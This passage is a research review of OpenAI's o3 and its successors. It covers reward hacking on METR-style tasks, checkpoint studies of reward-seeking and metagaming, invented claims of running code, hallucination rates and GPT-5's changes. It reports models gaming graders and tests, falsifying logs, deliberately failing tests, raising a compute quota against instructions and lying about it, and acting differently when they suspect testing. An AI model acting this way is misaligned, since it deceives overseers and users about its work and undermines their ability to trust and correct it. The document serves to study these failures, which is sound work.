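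A small replication found similar behavior. In December 2025, a participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, gave o3 the same task of speeding up a script. A language model acting as judge found reward hacking in all 10 runs. The obvious hack is to copy the finished reference model and skip the training. Telling o3 that it couldn't do this and had to train its own model didn't help. After the participant added a warning that any attempt at cheating would result in disqualification, the judge found hacking in only 3 of 10 runs.

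A drop from ten to three is unlikely to be chance, although the participant tried several prompts and relied on one automated judge. The threat worked when the clarification didn't. If o3 had been confused about the task, clarifying it should have helped, whereas the threat only added a consequence for cheating. That fits a model that is trying to get a good result from whoever is scoring it, but it also fits the game explanation, because people who cheat in games get disqualified. When the participant rewrote the prompt as a casual request from a colleague, o3 went back to hacking.

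### What happened during training

METR tested finished or nearly finished models, so it could only infer that training had caused the reward hacking. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, have since studied checkpoints saved while o3 was undergoing outcome-based reinforcement learning to make it more capable, before any safety training.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple test. The prompt specifies one kind of number but includes a stray tag suggesting that an odd number will earn a reward. A late checkpoint followed this hint more often than an early checkpoint or the released o3, however the researchers worded the instructions. The late checkpoint ignored the tag when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", so it wasn't just copying whatever stood out in the prompt. It sometimes followed the hint even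 after being told that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. When told that humans would review its reasoning, it sometimes concluded that this was a bluff.

The toy test puts the grader's supposed preference in the prompt, where a model may take it for a trick. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided this problem by changing what the model believed. They trained copies of each checkpoint on about 9,000 fake documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded double quotation marks in code while OpenAI's leadership wanted single ones. Another copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy then uses double quotes much more than the second, the model is following the grader's preference over its developer's.

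The researchers did this for several harmless matters of coding style, at four points in training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader as training went on, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it unlikely that the later checkpoints were just better at learning from documents.

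They then repeated the experiment with honesty. In this test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, and can only complete its task by breaking the promise. (OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo had seen o3 break a promise of this kind before release.)

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap, in points |
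|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before it saw any fake documents, so it seems to have already been acting as if finishing the task was what counted. The documents made a big difference only when they described a grader that wanted honesty.

These results are about reward-seeking, which isn't quite the same as reward hacking. In a shorter write-up, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can have a narrow habit of skipping difficult tests without thinking about its grader, and that a reward-seeker can behave perfectly well. They have some evidence that the two are linked. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests, and it followed the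 grader far more than the original did (a gap of 86 points instead of 33). This shows that training on hacking increases reward-seeking, but to explain METR's results, reward-seeking would have to increase hacking.

The study also covers a single training run. The increase was clearest on the short Python problems, and smaller and less certain on the agentic coding exercises, which look more like METR's tasks.

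Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya studied the same training run in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They found that o3 reasoned more and more about how its work would be graded, and increasingly searched its environment for a grader. In at least one test, this happened without its reasoning getting any longer. But the rate of successful reward hacking they observed during this training stayed very low.

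o3 probably didn't learn to hack by being rewarded for it thousands of times in training, unless OpenAI failed to notice. That is plausible, because hacks earn a reward only when the grader misses them. o3 could instead have learned to work out what the grader checks, which is useful even for honest work, and then carried this habit over to tasks where it could tamper with the scoring program. The checkpoint studies make it likely that training caused the behaviour METR saw, but nobody has demonstrated that it happened this way.

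### What safety training changed

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also compared the late checkpoint with the released o3 on tests of honesty and other good behaviour. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late checkpoint | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
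| Falsifying logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Claiming to have finished an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberately failing a test to avoid losing abilities | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

Log falsification almost disappeared, but deliberate failure became more common. Reasoning about grading hardly changed in the coding test, which is the closest of the three tests to METR's tasks.

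Even the improvement in the logs is ambiguous. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may have learned to do the right thing for the right reasons, or to stop writing down its reasoning about the grader. The same problem came up in the comments on the toy study, where one reader thought OpenAI had probably not trained o3 on anything like the number test, so its better score there was unlikely to come from cleverer cheating. One of the study's authors replied that when the released o3 resists the hint, it writes at length in its chain of thought that this looks like a test. The author hadn't yet checked whether that suspicion was causing the good behaviour in the toy test, though earlier work had found such an effect in other tests of o3.

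Safety training didn't eliminate reward hacking, since METR's kernel and programming-contest examples both come from the released model. The training probably reduced it in some settings, but METR's results can't show by how much, because OpenAI didn't say whether the earlier version METR measured had already been through safety training.

METR warned in its June report that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating could teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and suggested fixing the exploitable scoring program instead. Later OpenAI models still cheat. Højmark and colleagues note that in 2026 tests, METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold.

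## Invented actions and false facts in o3's answers

When o3 tampered with METR's scoring programs, its code comments usually revealed the tampering. It was less open in conversation, where Transluce found that it claimed to have run code when it had no way to run any. In OpenAI's tests, o3 gave false answers about people twice as often as o1 did.

### The code o3 claimed to have run

Transluce tested a pre-release version of o3 and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues). The model had no code tool in these tests, so any claim to have run a program was false.

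Human testers talked to o3 first and noticed the false claims. Transluce then automated the questioning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet to play the user and try to draw out more false claims. Another model graded the conversations, and the researchers clustered the transcripts to see which kinds of claim recurred.

In one conversation about modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, o3 invented a result and defended it when challenged. When it finally retracted the number, it wrote that it had "fat-fingered" the input, meaning that it had hit the wrong key, though it had no keyboard and had entered no input. The excuse is arguably worse than the wrong number, because a user who believed it would keep trusting o3's other calculations.

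Transluce also counted 71 times that o3 claimed to have run code on an external laptop. A programmer answering a question online might well write that truthfully, so o3 may have been imitating sentences from its training data.

In Transluce's tests, OpenAI's o-series reasoning models made false claims about running code more often than its GPT-series models. Transluce warned against using these rates to compare models' general truthfulness, because its automated questioners searched for one kind of falsehood in a situation chosen to bring it out.

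OpenAI's system card describes a similar case from Apollo Research's tests of o3 and o4-mini. An agent had 100 credits of computing time and was told not to change the quota, but it raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator asked about this, the agent claimed to have stayed within the original limit and made up another explanation for its success.

### How often o3 got facts wrong

OpenAI tested o3's factual knowledge with two sets of questions. PersonQA covers publicly available facts about people, and SimpleQA has about 4,000 short-answer questions on a wide range of subjects. The first two columns of figures below come from OpenAI's system card, and the last two are calculated from them.

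| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Answered | Right, as a share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | 92% | 64% |
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 63% | 75% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 84% | 43% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | 100% | 49% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 91% | 52% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 99% | 20% |

This assumes that OpenAI's accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, and that the model declined the rest. The card confusingly describes accuracy as covering "attempted answers". If both rates covered only attempted answers, they would add up to 100%, but o1's PersonQA rates add up to 63%. (The description could still be right for accuracy alone. In that case o1 answered only about 30% of PersonQA, which seems unlikely.)

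OpenAI said that o3 makes more correct claims and more false ones because it "tends to make more claims overall". For every 100 PersonQA questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. If it had been as accurate as o1 on the 92 questions it answered, it would have got about 23 wrong instead of 33. Answering more often therefore accounts for only about 7 of the 17 extra errors. The other 10 come from o3 being wrong more often when it did answer.

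That doesn't necessarily mean o3 knew less. The questions o1 declined were presumably harder, and a model that takes on harder questions will get more of them wrong. If o3 did as well as o1 on the 63 questions o1 answered, it got 12 of the other 29 right, or 41%. OpenAI could check this by comparing the two models on the questions they both answered. In the card, it said only that more research was needed to understand the results.

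OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world. That explains why it got only a fifth of the SimpleQA questions right, but not why it answered 99% of them.

### Does guessing pay?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for hallucination in language models generally, rather than in o3 specifically. Kalai and Nachum work at OpenAI.

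The argument has two parts. A model first learns from a huge body of text, and some facts in it, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that would let the model work out one from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so always guessing gives the best score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked gave no credit for abstaining.

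"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The deduction is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%.

Whether o3 improved on o1 depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With no penalty, o3 scores 59 points on PersonQA and o1 scores 47. With a one-point penalty, o1 leads by 31 to 26. Their scores are equal at a penalty of about 0.7, where answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 41%. o3's approach is therefore better for someone who wants an answer even if it has only a 40% chance of being right, but worse for almost everyone who has to rely on the answer.

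Some experiments suggest that rewards affect how often models hallucinate. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that gave models credit for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) cites a result by Yin linking reinforcement learning on school maths problems to hallucinations about tools. If that result holds up, training on maths problems could contribute to hallucinations in conversations like Transluce's.

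The evidence on made-up citations is more mixed. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, compared openly available models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for sources made the trained models fabricate far more, but had no such effect on most of the untrained ones. Naboulsi had predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication was most tempting, but it wasn't. The trained models may simply have been better at following the instruction to cite sources. Naboulsi's answer to whether the reward was responsible is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right because the study didn't vary the reward.

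The benchmark argument also does not easily explain differences between models. Anthropic's models compete on many of the same tests but guess much less. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 without browsing that summer and found that they refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On a test about people, o3 refused just over a tenth as often as the Claude models. It gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but also hallucinated more.

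A company can build a model that abstains even while leaderboards still reward guessing. But the two Claude models' abstaining wasn't very well targeted. On SimpleQA, their ratio of right answers to wrong ones was about the same as o3's. Either the Claude models knew less, or they declined many questions they would have got right.

### The objection that no reward can fix it

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, only produces plausible continuations of text, and that it makes things up because it has no internal way to detect when it lacks the facts. In their view, this is not guessing, because the model could not have held back. As evidence, they report that all false answers were prevented by the Licensing Oracle, a system that checks the model's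 claims against an outside store of facts and blocks those that fail.

This shows that an outside check can work, but it doesn't rule out that rewards can too. A model can decline to guess by writing "I don't know", and the Claude models did so constantly. Ackermann and Emanuilov reply that such a refusal is just another learned pattern of text. That may be true, but a user is still better off with a refusal than with a false birthday. Ackermann and Emanuilov also concede that incentives may make guesses less frequent, which is most of what must be true for the incentive account to hold.

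Their claim that models have no usable sense of what they don't know is harder to defend. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models can judge reasonably well how likely they are to be right on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. It also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs, but that proof doesn't explain why the rate rose from 16% in o1 to 33% in o3.

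### Missing tools and missing reasoning

OpenAI trained o3 to use a browser and run Python while it reasoned, but o3 had neither tool in the tests. OpenAI suggested that its models struggled on SimpleQA because they had been optimised on the assumption that they could browse. Transluce proposed a similar explanation for the invented code runs, which is that a model that has often earned rewards by running code may still claim to have run it when it no longer has the tool.

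o3 certainly did better with its tools. In OpenAI's test of short biographies without browsing, 24.2% of its factual claims were false. With browsing, OpenAI put the figure at 5.7%. But this is weak evidence about training, because a browser would help any model by supplying the facts. It doesn't show that o3 would have guessed less if it had trained without one.

A better test is to break a tool and check whether the model reports the fault. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered deceptively 61% of the time when its browsing tools were broken, and 87% of the time when OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts. These results fit the missing-tools explanation well. They also fit the incentive account, since a model never rewarded for reporting faults would have no incentive to report them.

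OpenAI's systems discard the model's chain of thought between turns of a conversation, which Transluce suggests is another reason for o3's false explanations. If the user asks how o3 got a number, it has the number but not the reasoning behind it. It has to reconstruct an explanation, and a typing mistake is a plausible one.

This could explain why o3 defended its inventions so elaborately, but it can't explain the original claim to have run code, which o3 made while its reasoning was still available. The explanation is a reasonable but untested guess, and it would be easy to test by repeating the conversations with the earlier reasoning left in.

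### Lies or errors?

Zvi Mowshowitz called this behavior lying in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, although he also loved the model and used it for most of his queries. OpenAI wrote mostly about hallucinations in April 2025, but by August it was calling o3's false claims about its actions "deception".

Whether a falsehood is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, and accuracy tests don't measure that. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tries to measure honesty separately from accuracy. It found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and that many leading models lied under pressure. OpenAI similarly defines lying as giving information the model knows to be false, despite having access to enough information.

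By that definition, most of o3's PersonQA errors probably weren't lies, because a model that gives the wrong birthday isn't concealing the right one. It can still be faulted for sounding certain.

Some of o3's claims about its coding work do qualify as lies. OpenAI asked o3 to sort a million integers in under a millisecond and to write tests proving that it had. In its chain of thought, o3 called the requirement unrealistic and planned to get around it by customising the tests. It then claimed to have completed the task. OpenAI noted that o3 was typically very explicit when it planned to lie. OpenAI also called these examples highly atypical because it had designed the scenarios to put models under stress.

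The invented code runs fall somewhere in between. o3 should have been able to tell that it had no code tool, but without the chain of thought we can't know whether it recognized this and claimed to have run code anyway. The later excuses look more like confabulation, if o3 had lost the record of what it did.

OpenAI later used an automated monitor to read o3's reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses. It misses some deception and wrongly flags some honest responses, and the figure includes both minor and serious cases. Still, the result suggests that the behaviour also occurs outside contrived tests.

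### What changed with GPT-5

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which included the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking as o3's successor. During training, OpenAI gave this model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In some of these tasks, tools were disabled or the image the user asked about was missing. The results come from OpenAI's system card and a chart OpenAI published with it.

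| Measure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench, a test of knowing when not to answer (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |
| Real-use responses flagged for deception | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| False claims in ChatGPT answers, with browsing | 12.7% | 4.5% |
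| ChatGPT answers with a major error, with browsing | 22.0% | 4.8% |
| Wrong answers on SimpleQA, without browsing | 46% | 40% |

The model improved most on broken tools and missing images, which are almost exactly what OpenAI trained it on. It improved much less on AbstentionBench and SimpleQA. It seems to have learned to recognise particular situations in which it should admit a problem, more than it has become better in general at detecting gaps in its knowledge.

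The ChatGPT figures are stronger evidence because they come from prompts that resemble what people ask. gpt-5-thinking's lower error rate doesn't come mainly from making fewer claims, since it made about 7.2 correct claims per response, compared with o3's 7.7. Combined with the error rates, these counts imply roughly one false claim per response for o3 and one in every three responses for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI used a language model to grade the responses, and human checkers agreed with it 75% of the time, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

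The same chart shows that GPT-4o made false claims at a rate of 12.9%. o3 was therefore about as reliable as the model most people were already using when it had a browser and was answering everyday questions. The high rates in o3's system card come from difficult questions that it had to answer from memory.

OpenAI's smaller reasoning models provide the clearest evidence that a model can learn to abstain. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong in the August tests. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and only 26% wrong, and abstained on the rest. This is hard to reconcile with the view that training can't teach a transformer when to abstain, but OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

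(o3's own SimpleQA score rose from 49% in April to 54% in August. OpenAI says that its comparisons use the latest versions of live models and may differ from the figures published at launch. Small differences between system cards therefore don't mean much.)

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* adds a caution about the deception results. In 14% of samples, GPT-5 showed awareness that someone was testing its alignment, and Apollo Research couldn't rule out that the model behaves better in tests than in real use.

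Later versions did not improve on every measure. OpenAI reported that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 got 52% of SimpleQA questions wrong, up from 49% for the August version. Those scores are close to those of GPT-5's fast model, so they are probably weak evidence about o3's direct successors. In December 2025, OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* presented an early method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken a shortcut.

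OpenAI was still testing for deception in March 2026, when it released GPT-5.4 Thinking. It reran the tests from the GPT-5 system card and added two for behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. One of these behaviours was using a calculator tool to avoid having to cite sources.
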